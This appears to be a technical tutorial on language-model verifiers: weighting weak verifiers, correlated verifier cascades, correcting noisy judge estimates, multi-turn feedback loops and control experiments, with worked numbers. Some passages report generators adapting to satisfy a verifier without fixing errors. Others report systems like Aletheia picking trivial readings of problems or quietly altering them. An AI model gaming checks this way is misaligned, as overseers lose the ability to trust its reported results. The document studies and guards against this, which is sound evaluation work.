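Different models make different mistakes, so combining their verdicts can correct errors that one model repeats on every pass. Some verifiers should get more weight than others, but measuring how good each one is normally takes many labels. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) describes Weaver, a method first released in June 2025 that estimates the weights mostly from how often the verifiers agree.

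To see how this is possible, write *J* for a verifier's TPR minus its FPR, and *a* for the share of answers that are correct. Assume that two verifiers' mistakes are independent, so that they agree more often than chance only because both respond to whether the answer is correct. Then

P(both accept) − P(1 accepts) × P(2 accepts) = *a*(1 − *a*) × *J*₁ × *J*₂

Everything on the left-hand side can be counted without labels. Three verifiers give three such equations, one for each pair, with three unknown values of *J*. Suppose half of the answers are correct and the left-hand sides are 0.06 for verifiers 1 and 2, 0.03 for 1 and 3, and 0.02 for 2 and 3. If the verifiers are better than chance, the solution is *J*₁ = 0.6, *J*₂ = 0.4 and *J*₃ = 0.2.

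This calculation gives wrong results when verifiers share mistakes. If verifiers 1 and 2 tend to accept the same wrong answers, the excess agreement between them might be 0.12 instead of 0.06. The same equations then give 0.85, 0.57 and 0.14, which overrates the two verifiers that share mistakes and underrates the independent one.

Weaver applies this idea to 33 open models. It converts their scores into accept or reject verdicts, drops the least useful verifiers, and searches for the error rates that best fit the observed agreement. It needs labels for only about 1% of the questions, mainly to estimate *a*. It then combines the verdicts on each answer. Each acceptance multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by TPR/FPR, and each rejection multiplies them by (1 − TPR)/(1 − FPR). For a verifier with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, an acceptance triples the odds and a rejection divides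 them by seven.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B answer each question 100 times and compared ways of choosing one answer. They averaged the results over four benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge.

| Method of choosing | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Unweighted average of ten highly ranked scoring models | 69.1% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
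| Oracle label (pass@100) | 91.9% |

Weaver closed about four-fifths of the gap between choosing the most common answer and choosing with the oracle label. Running 33 verifiers on 100 answers takes a lot of compute, but a small model trained to imitate Weaver's combined scores kept about 98% of its accuracy.

Adding more verifiers brought diminishing gains, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute to shared biases on hard questions. They also tried fitting separate weights for easy and hard questions, with difficulty measured by the ratio of correct to incorrect answers. Computing that ratio requires labels, so anyone using this variant without them needs another way to estimate difficulty.

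### Requiring several verifiers to accept

A stricter approach is to keep an answer only if several verifiers in a row accept it. Suppose that half of the answers are correct and that every verifier has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%. If the verifiers' errors are independent, a correct answer passes *k* checks with probability TPRᵏ and a wrong one with probability FPRᵏ. Among the survivors,

correct : wrong = *a* × TPRᵏ : (1 − *a*) × FPRᵏ

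Each check therefore triples the ratio of correct to wrong answers. After three checks the ratio is 27 to 1, so 96% of the answers that pass all three are correct.

Suppose a fifth of the wrong answers pass every verifier's check, while the rest pass each check with probability 0.125. The average FPR is still 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 30%, so measuring each verifier separately would not reveal the difference. After three checks, 20.2% of the wrong answers and 72.9% of the correct ones remain, and only 78% of the remaining answers are correct.

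| Checks passed | Correct answers that survive | Accuracy of survivors, independent errors | Accuracy of survivors, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 81% | 90% | 79% |
| 3 | 73% | 96% | 78% |
| 5 | 59% | 99.6% | 75% |
| 10 | 35% | 99.998% | 64% |

When verifiers share errors, the first check removes most of the wrong answers that are easy to catch. Two-thirds of the wrong answers that reach the second verifier are ones that fool every verifier, so it accepts 71% of the wrong answers it receives instead of 30%. The third verifier accepts 95% of the remaining wrong answers but only 90% of the correct ones, which slightly lowers the share of correct answers among those accepted.

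*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* proves a general version of this. If verifiers never reject a correct answer but some wrong answers pass more easily than others, each extra check provides less evidence than the one before. If verifiers do reject correct answers, the outcome depends on whether they reject the same ones each time. In the example, each correct answer has a fresh 10% chance of rejection at every check, so accuracy eventually falls. If the verifiers always rejected the same tenth of correct answers, accuracy would level off at 82%.

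In a system that retries until an answer passes, rejecting correct answers lowers accuracy as well as wasting time, because each retry is another chance for the generator to produce a wrong answer that passes. The paper, however, suggests that these rejections only waste time.

A simple test for shared errors is to run the checks twice on the generator's wrong answers. With independent errors and an FPR of 30%, 9% of them would pass both times, compared with 21% in the example with shared errors. Two passes are not enough to tell whether some wrong answers would pass every time. In the paper's simulations, 5 passes barely distinguished wrong answers that always passed from ones that passed 97% of the time, and the difference became clear only with 50. The paper does not test its theory on real verifiers. If the test finds shared errors, a different kind of check, such as a program or an unrelated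 model, should help more than another pass.

### Estimating accuracy from unlabeled answers

When there are too few oracle labels for every answer, the correction introduced earlier can estimate accuracy from the verdicts. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes it with the TNR:

*a* = (share accepted + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

If the verifier accepts 60% of the answers, with a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.7, the true accuracy is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 50%. The acceptance rate alone overstates it by 10 percentage points. With these rates, the two kinds of error cancel when the true accuracy is 75%, and above that the acceptance rate is too low.

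The correction fails if the rates come from questions or generators on which the verifier behaves differently. If the TNR on the new answers were 0.5 instead of 0.7, the same 60% acceptance rate would mean an accuracy of 25%. Fiedler measured a verifier's rates on one model's answers and used them to compare two models. On biology questions, this gave a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

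The formula also becomes unstable as its divisor, TPR + TNR − 1, approaches 0, as it did for the untrained Gemma 3 4B. This divisor equals *J*, and Fiedler recommends reporting it with an interval for every model compared before trusting any corrected result.

### How many labels the correction saves

The interval for the corrected accuracy has to allow for uncertainty in the verifier's rates. Lee and colleagues use this variance, with small adjustments for small samples:

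variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *a*² × TPR(1 − TPR)/*m*₁ + (1 − *a*)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/*m*₀] / (TPR + TNR − 1)²

Here *p* is the share accepted among *n* unlabeled answers, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of labeled correct and incorrect answers used to measure the rates. In the example above, with 1,000 unlabeled answers and 100 labeled ones of each kind, the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 60%. Even unlimited verdicts on unlabeled answers would narrow it only to 41–59%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the labeled answers.

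It can therefore be better to spend the labels on a random sample of the answers and ignore the verifier. A third option, PPI++, labels a random sample and uses the verdicts to adjust the result:

*a* = share correct in the sample + λ × (share accepted overall − share accepted in the sample)

The weight λ is larger for better verifiers. Suppose 52% of the sample is correct, and the verifier accepts 62% of the sample but only 60% of all the answers. The sample was probably a little too easy, so with λ = 0.625 the estimate falls from 52% to about 51%.

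The table compares the three methods with 200 labels, a true accuracy of 50% and unlimited verdicts, using the usual approximate intervals.

| Use of the 200 labels | TPR 90%, TNR 70% | TPR and TNR both 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, no verifier | ±6.9 points | ±6.9 points |
| Correction, 100 labels of each kind | ±8.9 points | ±3.4 points |
| PPI++, random sample | ±5.5 points | ±3.0 points |

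If TPR and TNR are equal and half of the answers are correct, the correction beats plain labeling only when both rates exceed about 85%. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven models was accurate enough to judge human preferences on Chatbot Arena, where users compare two responses. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on a different benchmark, AlpacaEval.

PPI++ looks like the best choice in the table, but it needs a random sample of the answers being evaluated. If the share of correct answers is different in the labeled sample, as it usually is when that sample is balanced, PPI++ becomes biased. The correction still works in that case if the verifier's error rates are the same in both sets.

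The interval is easiest to calculate by simulation. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar, and measured its error rates on 164 labeled pairs. Each of 10,000 simulation rounds resampled whole papers, drew new error rates consistent with the labeled pairs, and applied the correction again. If a verifier made no mistakes on a small labeled set, its error rate should still vary in the simulation. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) does this with a Bayesian method. In its example, the correction reduced a difference between two experimental conditions from 11.3 points to 3.2. The study's main rater, also a language model, measured a difference of 7.0, so the corrected figure was nearly as far off as the raw one.

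### Asking the oracle when the verifier is unsure

When answers arrive one at a time, the verifier can send only the doubtful ones to the oracle. Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, give each verifier two thresholds. The verifier accepts answers that score above the upper threshold, rejects those that score below the lower one, and sends the rest to the oracle.

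The oracle also checks a random share of the confident verdicts, since the verifier's confident errors would otherwise go undetected. Suppose the aim is to accept at most 20% of wrong answers. Each time the oracle finds a wrong answer, the upper threshold rises by 0.8 of a step if the verifier had accepted it and falls by 0.2 of a step if not. These movements balance when the verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers. If the oracle checks only a tenth of confident verdicts, each of those labels counts ten times as much.

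The full method, OMVV, also learns which of several verifiers to use. Hajihashemi and Shen prove that, with high probability, the shares of wrong answers accepted and correct answers rejected exceed their targets by at most a margin that shrinks as more answers arrive. This holds even if the questions change over time. They also prove that OMVV's choice of verifiers scores almost as well in the long run as always using the best one, where the score combines cost and agreement with the oracle.

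The test used 200 logic puzzles, with five answers to each from GPT-4o-mini. A program served as the oracle, at an assumed cost of 1 per label. The two verifiers cost 0.1 and 0.2 per answer. The target for both kinds of error was 20%.

| | Qwen2 1.5B alone | Qwen2.5 3B alone | OMVV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 75.0% | 72.5% | 85.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 56% | 84% | 18% |
| Correct answers rejected | 16% | 2% | 20% |
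| Answers sent to the oracle | 27% | 20% | 25% |
| Average cost per answer | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

OMVV met both targets with labels for a quarter of the answers. It also uses how many of the generator's five answers agree, which may account for some of the improvement. The experiments do not separate the effect of this agreement from that of switching between verifiers. On two of the other three datasets, the "oracle" was GPT-4o, whose labels can be wrong.

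### Ranking answers before an expensive check

Sometimes the aim is to find one correct answer to each question with as few resources as possible. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) studies systems that generate answers, score them with a lightweight model, and have an oracle check the most promising ones until one passes.

If the chance that an answer is correct is known for each score, the best policy is to check only answers whose chance exceeds a fixed threshold. Suppose generating and scoring an answer takes 1 unit of resources and checking it takes 10. One answer in five gets a high score, and these are correct half the time, compared with 5% for the rest. Checking only the high-scoring answers takes 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 units per answer generated and finds a correct one with probability 0.1, so each correct answer takes 30 units on average. Checking every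 answer takes 11 units and finds a correct one with probability 0.14, or about 79 units per correct answer.

Nobody knows these chances in advance, and they differ between questions. The paper's method, ADAP, starts with a small budget, generates some answers and checks the highest-scoring ones. If none is correct, it roughly doubles the budget, generates more answers and ranks them together with the unchecked ones. The search therefore ends quickly on easy questions.

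Dughmi and colleagues prove that ADAP's expected cost is at most 154 times that of the best policy with full knowledge. The bound is too loose to predict actual costs, but it holds for both easy and hard questions. It assumes that a higher score never means a lower chance of being correct. Without some assumption about the scores, no method can guarantee a fixed ratio. For example, if a check costs 1,000 times as much as an answer, every method's worst-case cost is at least 250 times the best possible.

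The experiments used the same costs of 1 and 10. On 27 competition mathematics problems, ADAP generated 274 answers and checked 155 on average. A fixed plan of generating 266 answers and checking the best 155 had the same cost but found a correct answer in only 74% of trials. On 83 programming problems, the best fixed plan at ADAP's average cost succeeded in 88%. ADAP always succeeded only because the tests left out problems with no correct answer among the samples, including 33 of the original 60 in mathematics. It would never stop on such a problem, so a real system needs a limit on total cost. An average of 155 checks is practical only when a program does the checking.

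ADAP's labels can't be used to estimate how often the generator is right, because they cover mainly the highest-scoring answers and ADAP stops collecting them at the first success. Anyone using ADAP should therefore set aside part of the label budget for a random sample. OMVV's labels are easier to reuse, because the experimenter knows the probability of each check and can weight the labels accordingly.

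## Running a multi-turn feedback loop

In a feedback loop, the verifier's criticism affects which answers it judges next, so the TPR and FPR measured in a single-turn check may no longer hold.

### The loop and its settings

The basic loop has five steps:

1. The generator answers the question.
2. The verifier reads the question and the latest answer, then gives a verdict and written feedback.
3. A program logs the round along with the oracle label, which neither model sees.
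4. If the stopping rule applies, or the loop has reached its round limit, the program returns an answer and ends the loop.
5. Otherwise, the generator reads the feedback and writes a new answer, and the loop goes back to step 2.

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, define a version of the loop that ends when the verifier first accepts an answer or after a fixed number of rounds. Several other settings remain open.

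A generator that sees only the question, its last answer and the feedback may repeat a mistake from two rounds earlier. In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes proofs for open mathematical problems. They found that models tended to abandon a plan at the first difficult step and switch to another. So for hard problems, a separate model writes the plan after seeing the earlier plans and why they failed.

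In the revision prompt, Qi and colleagues tell the generator to "address all the issues raised by the critic". If the critic is mistaken, a generator that follows this instruction may replace a correct answer with a wrong one. A safer prompt would let the generator keep its answer if it can show that the objection is wrong.

The verifier should see only the question and the finished answer. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system with a Generator, a Verifier and a Reviser. They found that separating the final answer from the reasoning behind it let the model spot flaws it had missed while writing. One possible explanation they give is that a long chain of reasoning lends misleading support to a wrong solution. An and colleagues saw a similar problem when a model wrote and checked a proof in the same conversation.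 Using separate conversations removed the shared reasoning, but the same model still accepted too many flawed proofs.

Feedback can determine the next step as well as list errors. In QED's mode for hard problems, one model decides whether to revise the proof, revise the plan or start again with a new plan. Similarly, in Aletheia, a solution that needs only minor fixes goes to the Reviser, according to a flowchart from Google DeepMind (2026).

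Stopping rules differ in strictness. Rethlas, an open-source system described in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), accepts a proof only when the verifier's report lists no critical errors and no gaps. In QED, a separate model reads the verification reports and decides whether to continue.

Qi and colleagues allowed up to 4 revisions, and Wu and Raghunathan allowed up to 20 rounds. In Wu and Raghunathan's best setup, pass@k generally improved over the first 10 rounds. For large k, it eventually peaked and then fell, and the peak often came later on harder problems. The best way to set the round limit is to run a small trial on questions of the intended difficulty.

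If the verifier never accepts an answer, the program can return the last one or none at all. Aletheia, which can return none, answered 29 of 30 olympiad-style problems with 96% accuracy. On a set of PhD-level exercises, its accuracy was over 82%, but it answered fewer than 60% of them. Accuracy on answered questions should therefore be reported with the share of questions answered.

### What to log

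The log should have one row per round. Here is a possible run on the two-person puzzle from the beginning, where the right answer is "A knight, B knave":

| Round | Answer | Verdict | Oracle label | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A knave, B knight | Reject | Incorrect | |
| 2 | A knight, B knave | Reject | Correct | Wrong to right |
| 3 | A knave, B knave | Accept | Incorrect | Right to wrong |

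The final label alone would show only that the loop failed. The full log shows that the generator found the right answer in round 2 and that a false negative made it try again. The program should also save the feedback so a person can check whether the objection in round 2 made sense.

If there is enough compute, every loop should run to the round limit, even after the verifier accepts an answer. The experimenter can then use the same log to work out where each stopping rule would have ended the loop and which answer the loop would have returned.

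### One revision under three stopping rules

Qi and colleagues counted the changes when Gemma 3 4B revised its answers to 100 Knights and Knaves puzzles once, using its own feedback:

| First answer | Right after revision | Wrong after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Right (59) | 47 | 12 |
| Wrong (41) | 27 | 14 |

Revision corrected 27 of the 41 wrong answers, a repair rate of 66%. It also made 12 of the 59 right answers wrong, a damage rate of 20%.

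If the loop revises every answer, accuracy rises from 59% to 74%, because 47 answers stay right and 27 become right. With only 100 puzzles, the 95% interval for this 15-point improvement runs from about 3 to 27 points.

Oracle stopping, which is possible only on questions with known answers, gives a much higher accuracy. The 59 right answers stay unchanged and the generator revises only the wrong ones, so accuracy reaches 59 + 27 = 86%.

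Under verifier stopping, the generator revises only the answers that the verifier rejects. The single-turn check of the same model gave a TPR of 52% and an FPR of 42%. If the verdict on an answer is unrelated to its chance of being repaired or spoiled, the result is as follows:

- The verifier accepts 30.7 of the 59 right answers. The other 28.3 go back for revision, and 22.6 of them stay right.
- It accepts 17.2 of the 41 wrong answers, which stay wrong. The other 23.8 go back for revision, and 15.7 of them become right.

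Accuracy is then about 69%. This is better than not revising at all, but 5 points worse than ignoring the verdicts and revising everything. By accepting answers, the verifier protects about 6 right ones from damage, but it also prevents about 11 repairs. With these flip counts, verifier stopping beats revising everything only if

TPR × 12 > FPR × 27

so the TPR has to be more than 2.25 times the FPR. For the untrained Gemma verifier it is only 1.2 times as high. The self-trained verifier, with a TPR of 62% and an FPR of 18%, passes easily, and would give an accuracy of about 77% if the repair and damage rates stayed the same.

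The 69% depends heavily on the assumption about verdicts. The verifier may write its most useful feedback on the mistakes it recognizes, in which case more of the repairs would be kept. The answers that revision spoils may also be the ones the verifier wrongly objected to. The four counts and the two error rates are compatible with any accuracy from 57% to 83%. Logging the verdict next to each flip removes the need for this assumption.

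### What happens after more revisions

Suppose that the loop revises every answer in every round, and that the repair rate *r* and the damage rate *d* stay constant. If *p*ₜ is the share of right answers after *t* revisions, then

*p*ₜ₊₁ = *p*ₜ(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*ₜ)*r*

Accuracy stops changing when as many answers go wrong as become right, which happens at

*p* = *r* / (*r* + *d*) = 0.66 / (0.66 + 0.20) ≈ 76%

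Gemma would almost reach this level after two revisions. The starting accuracy does not appear in the formula, so a generator that began at 10% would end at the same level if it had the same two rates. Even after accuracy levels off, about 16 of the 100 puzzles would go from right to wrong in each round, and about 16 others from wrong to right, so a flat accuracy curve does not show that the answers have stopped changing.

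Qi and colleagues found that the smaller Gemma 3 1B made harmful changes nearly as often as helpful ones. According to the formula, such a model is already close to its long-run level, so further rounds would improve it little.

The repair rate is unlikely to stay constant, because the puzzles still wrong after several attempts tend to be the hard ones. In another count by Qi and colleagues, Gemma 3 4B needed fewer than three revision steps to reach a correct answer on 4 of 100 puzzles, three to five on 87, and more than five on 9. At a constant repair rate of 66%, only about 12% of wrong answers would need three or more revisions. The two counts probably covered different puzzles or defined a step differently. The 76% therefore only illustrates how the rates combine and should not be read as a forecast.

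### Why precision can fall as coverage rises

With verifier stopping, each further round gives the verifier another chance to accept something. In the simplest case, all questions are equally hard, each new answer is right with the same probability *a*, and the verifier's rates do not change. The verifier accepts a share *s* of the answers in each round:

*s* = *a* × TPR + (1 − *a*) × FPR

coverage after *t* rounds = 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵗ

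Precision is *a* × TPR / *s* in every round, so further rounds raise coverage and leave precision unchanged.

This changes when some questions are harder than others. Suppose the generator solves half of the questions 90% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, and the verifier has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 20% on both halves. The table compares this test with one where the generator's accuracy is 47.5% on every question, which is the average of the two halves.

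| Rounds | Coverage, equal difficulty | Precision, equal difficulty | Coverage, mixed difficulty | Precision, mixed difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 80% | 53% | 80% |
| 2 | 78% | 80% | 69% | 74% |
| 3 | 90% | 80% | 77% | 70% |
| 5 | 98% | 80% | 87% | 64% |
| No limit | 100% | 80% | 100% | 58% |

Both tests look the same after one round. In the first round of the mixed test, the verifier accepts an answer to 83% of the easy questions but only 24% of the hard ones, so most of the questions left for later rounds are hard. Accepted answers are right 98% of the time on easy questions and 19% of the time on hard ones. Once the verifier has accepted an answer to every question, precision is the average of the two, 58%.

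Answers accepted in the latest rounds are the least reliable. In the mixed test, 54% of the answers accepted in round 2 are right, compared with 31% in round 3 and 20% in round 5. Experimenters should therefore report precision separately for each round, because the cumulative figure obscures how inaccurate the late answers are.

A low round limit can therefore be worthwhile. If the loop stops after two rounds and leaves the remaining questions unanswered, 51% of all questions get a right answer, 18% a wrong one and 31% none. Without a limit, 58% get a right answer and 42% a wrong one, so the extra rounds add 7 percentage points of right answers and 24 of wrong ones.

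Successful revisions, by contrast, raise precision. With Gemma's repair and damage rates, 64% of the answers accepted in the first round would be right. If the loop continued until the verifier had accepted everything, about 71% of all the accepted answers would be right, because the later answers would be better than the first ones. Whether precision rises or falls in a real loop depends on which effect is stronger.

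The two kinds of verifier error also have different effects in a loop. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) show mathematically that, when a verifier checks reasoning step by step, how often the system produces wrong reasoning depends on how often the verifier accepts faulty steps. Rejecting a correct step usually does less harm, because the generator can try again. Gemma's flip rates fit this pattern. Accepting a wrong answer gives up a 66% chance that Gemma would correct it, while rejecting a right answer creates a 20% chance that Gemma will change it to a wrong one.

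Retries still carry a risk. Balcan and colleagues construct a generator that changes its behavior after a single mistaken rejection and then makes a hidden error. A verifier trained on a fixed set of expert-checked examples would rarely have seen that error and could easily accept it.

### When the generator adapts to the verifier

The examples so far use the same FPR in every round. In practice it can rise, because the generator can use the feedback to remove what the verifier objected to without fixing the mistake. In the two-person puzzle, the verifier might object that B would be a knight making a false statement. The generator could then keep its wrong answer and leave B's statement out of the explanation, which gives the verifier less to criticize. If this raised the FPR from 20% to 40% in the equal-difficulty example, the precision of newly accepted answers would fall from 80% to 67%.

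Wu and Raghunathan looked for this effect on about 300 competition mathematics problems, with Qwen3-8B as both generator and verifier. The model had solved half of the problems in fewer than 20% of its attempts and had failed all 32 attempts at each of the others. For each problem, they ran 32 separate loops of up to 20 rounds. The untrained verifier gave higher scores from round to round, but accuracy hardly changed.

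They also plotted precision against coverage after each round. With the untrained verifier, more rounds did not make the accepted answers more reliable. A verifier trained to imitate the feedback it gives when it can see a reference solution had three to five times the untrained verifier's precision at the same coverage. Its precision also rose as coverage grew, which suggests that its feedback led to real repairs.

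The untrained verifier did no better on science questions. On hard ones, accuracy was 11.5% without verification and 11.4% with the loop. On the hardest, it rose from 1.5% to 2.1%. With trained verifiers, the loop reached 42.4% on the hard questions and 21.0% on the hardest.

Rising scores are not proof of adaptation by themselves. If the average includes loops that have already ended, every acceptance adds a high score that stays in the average for all later rounds. Falling precision can also come from mixed difficulty, as in the table above. Two checks help to separate these causes:

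- Compare the verifier's FPR on wrong revised answers with its FPR on new first attempts at the same questions. A higher FPR on the revisions points to adaptation, because the questions are the same.
- Have a second verifier, whose feedback the generator never sees, judge the answers from every round. If only the first verifier's scores rise, the generator is probably learning to satisfy that verifier.

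### How accepted proofs fared with mathematicians

Research mathematics is a hard test for these loops because a proof can be many pages long and few people can check it. The table shows how experts judged the answers that two systems had accepted.

| System and problems | Accepted answers judged | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, open Erdős problems | 200 | 63 |
| Aletheia, FirstProof | 12 | 9 |
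| QED, open research projects | 17 | 17 |

In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia on 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Aletheia returned 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians could definitively judge 200 of these, and found 137 fundamentally flawed.

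The verifier did not accept every answer, despite the low precision of 31.5%. Excluding the 12 ambiguous cases, Aletheia failed to return a correct answer to 625 of the problems, and it returned a flawed answer to only 22% of those. Flawed answers still outnumbered correct ones because Aletheia could solve so few of the problems.

Only 13 of the 63 correct answers addressed the question Erdős meant to ask. The other 50 were valid under some reading of the problem, often one that made it trivial. Sometimes the problem was misstated, either in the database or by Erdős himself. More often, a technical term had several accepted meanings and Aletheia did not have the database's definitions. A verifier given the same statement cannot detect either problem.

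The loop can also exploit ambiguous questions. Feng and colleagues observed that Aletheia tends to choose whichever reading is easiest to answer, even when an expert would see that nobody intended it. An and colleagues found models changing the problem itself, for instance by adding an assumption or proving only a special case. QED's verifier therefore starts by comparing the proved claim with the original problem word by word, and rejects the proof if they differ at all.

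FirstProof is a set of ten problems from mathematicians' own unpublished research. Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on it twice in February 2026, with newer models than in the Erdős study. Both runs returned answers to the same six problems. By majority opinion, experts judged four of the six correct in one run and five in the other. Feng and colleagues also report a best-of-two result, which counts all six as solved, but it relies on the experts to pick the better answer. The combined result of 9 correct answers out of 12 is a fairer estimate of how often an accepted answer is correct.

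QED did better still. With GPT-5.5 as both prover and verifier, it accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts agreed with all 17. In the terms used here, that is a precision of 100%, though An and colleagues call it a false positive rate of zero. If the 17 proofs were independent, the 95% interval for precision would extend down to 82%. The real uncertainty is larger, because QED solved only 5 of its 18 projects and many of the 17 proofs probably come from the same few. The experts did not check the 197 rejected candidates, so the TPR is unknown.

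The result suggests that a model can check its own proofs well if the procedure is strict enough. QED's verifier first compares the claim with the problem, then looks up each cited theorem in its source, checks that the proof covers every subgoal, and finally goes through the argument step by step. The comparison with Aletheia is loose, however, because the problems and the underlying models were different.

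Experts do not always agree on whether a proof is complete. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's original answer to one Erdős problem, and four considered it correct. The fifth objected that the proof appealed to "standard comparison theorems" without giving details. They still disagreed after discussing it, so the paper used the answer from another run.

Low precision wastes the experts' time. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, calculate how many accepted answers experts must review to find each correct one, which is one divided by precision. In the Erdős study, this was 3.2 reviews per correct answer, or about 15 per correct answer to the intended question. When correct answers are rare, lowering the FPR saves the most work. Nie and colleagues therefore reject as many wrong answers as possible while keeping nearly all the right ones.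 Their method, OSVerify, first searches the whole solution and its parts for possible errors, then checks whether each one is real and serious. With at most 5% of correct solutions rejected, experts would have on average 46% fewer wrong solutions to review than with voting over repeated verdicts.

OSVerify also served as the verifier in a Rethlas loop that helped to settle three open conjectures in the Langlands program. Experts have confirmed the proofs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* gives another example, the Manin constant conjecture in number theory. GPT-6 Astra needed many rounds of human guidance to prove it through its ordinary web interface, but with Rethlas and OSVerify it produced a correct proof without any. These results do not include a count of accepted proofs that turned out to be wrong, so they cannot be compared with the precision figures for Aletheia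 and QED.

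## Control conditions for a feedback loop

Accuracy can rise in a feedback loop because the feedback is useful, because the generator gets extra attempts, or because the oracle label stops the loop when the answer is correct. People who build these loops usually want to know whether the feedback helps, so they need control conditions that each remove one possible cause and leave the rest of the loop unchanged.

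### Removing the stop signal

In the best-known example, from October 2023, Huang and colleagues repeated earlier experiments in which models had seemed to correct their own reasoning. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 answered a question, looked for problems in its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. Huang and colleagues ran the loop with oracle stopping, as in the earlier experiments, and then without it. The table gives results for the GSM8K word problems and for CommonSenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options.

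| Model and questions | First answer | Two rounds, oracle stopping | Two rounds, no label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |

Every score rose with oracle stopping and fell without it. GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 41.8% on CommonSenseQA, so it must have changed at least 45% of its right answers to wrong ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in this dataset often look relevant, so asking the model to find problems can push it toward one of them.

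The wording of the prompt explains only part of this. In the later version of their paper, Huang and colleagues used a neutral prompt that told the model its answer might be correct or incorrect. After two rounds on CommonSenseQA, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy had dropped by only 1 point, but Llama 2 70B's had dropped from 64% to 36.5%.

Under oracle stopping, the loop never revises a correct answer, so the damage rate is zero. The repair rate can't be negative, so accuracy either rises or stays the same.

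Under oracle stopping, where the loop ends once an answer matches the correct label, even a generator that ignored the feedback and answered at random would improve on its first answers. Comparing the loop's final answers with the first ones therefore doesn't show whether the feedback helped. The experimenter can take the label out of the loop, as Huang and colleagues did, or let the control condition use the same label to decide when to stop.

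### Guessing by elimination

On multiple-choice questions, the simplest control that uses the same label is a random guesser. It starts with the model's first answers and, whenever the label shows that an answer is wrong, replaces it with a random untried option.

With five options, four remain after a wrong first answer, so the first retry is right a quarter of the time. If it fails, three options remain, and the second retry is right a third of the time. Both retries fail with probability 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, so two retries repair half of the wrong answers:

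GPT-3.5: 75.8% + 24.2% / 2 = 87.9%

GPT-4: 82.0% + 18.0% / 2 = 91.0%

After four retries, the guesser has tried every option and scores 100%.

Huang and colleagues included this baseline in the first version of their paper but not in the later one. GPT-3.5's 89.7% beat guessing by less than 2 points, and GPT-4's 85.5% was 5.5 points worse than guessing. On its 200 test questions, GPT-4 corrected only 7 of its 36 wrong answers, while guessing would correct 18 on average. Guessing would do that badly less than once in 1,000 tests. GPT-4 probably did worse because it tended to keep its first answer, which wastes a retry when the label has ruled that answer out.

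For *m* options, *r* retries and a first-answer accuracy of *x*, the guesser's expected accuracy is

*x* + (1 − *x*) × *r* / (*m* − 1)

In a Knights and Knaves puzzle with two people, ruling out the wrong answer and guessing among the rest corrects a third of the errors in a single retry. With eight people, two such retries correct less than 1%. Elimination is therefore a useful control only when there are few possible answers.

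### Asking again without feedback

For tasks with many possible answers, the control is resampling. The generator gets the same question again, with no feedback and no record of earlier attempts, and resampling stops under the same rule as the feedback loop.

How much resampling can raise accuracy depends on that rule. When Gemma 3 4B revised each of its answers to 100 puzzles once, its accuracy rose from 59% to 74%. Drawing a fresh answer to every puzzle instead would leave the expected accuracy at 59%, because a second attempt is no better on average than a first. Extra attempts alone therefore can't explain the rise.

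With oracle stopping, the same revision reached 86%. Resampling only the wrong answers could reach up to about 83% (59 + 41 × 0.59) if all the puzzles were equally hard, and less if the wrong answers were mostly to hard puzzles. Most of the 27-point gain might therefore have been achieved without any feedback.

Stechly and colleagues ran this control with the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on the Game of 24, graph coloring, and planning tasks. In Blocksworld, the model has to list the moves that rearrange blocks into a given pattern. Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the actions and facts renamed, so that a move might be called "feast" and a condition "harmony".

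In the basic loop, GPT-4 checked its own answers for up to 15 rounds. In other conditions, an exact checker, a program that never makes a mistake, replaced GPT-4 as the verifier. The program gave one of three levels of feedback: only that the answer was wrong, a description of the first error, or a list of all the errors. The Game of 24 had only the first two levels, and its error message gave the value of the proposed expression. The table gives the share of 100 questions solved, as reported in the version published in 2025.

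| | Game of 24 | Graph coloring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| Loop, GPT-4 checks itself | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Loop, exact checker, "wrong" only | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
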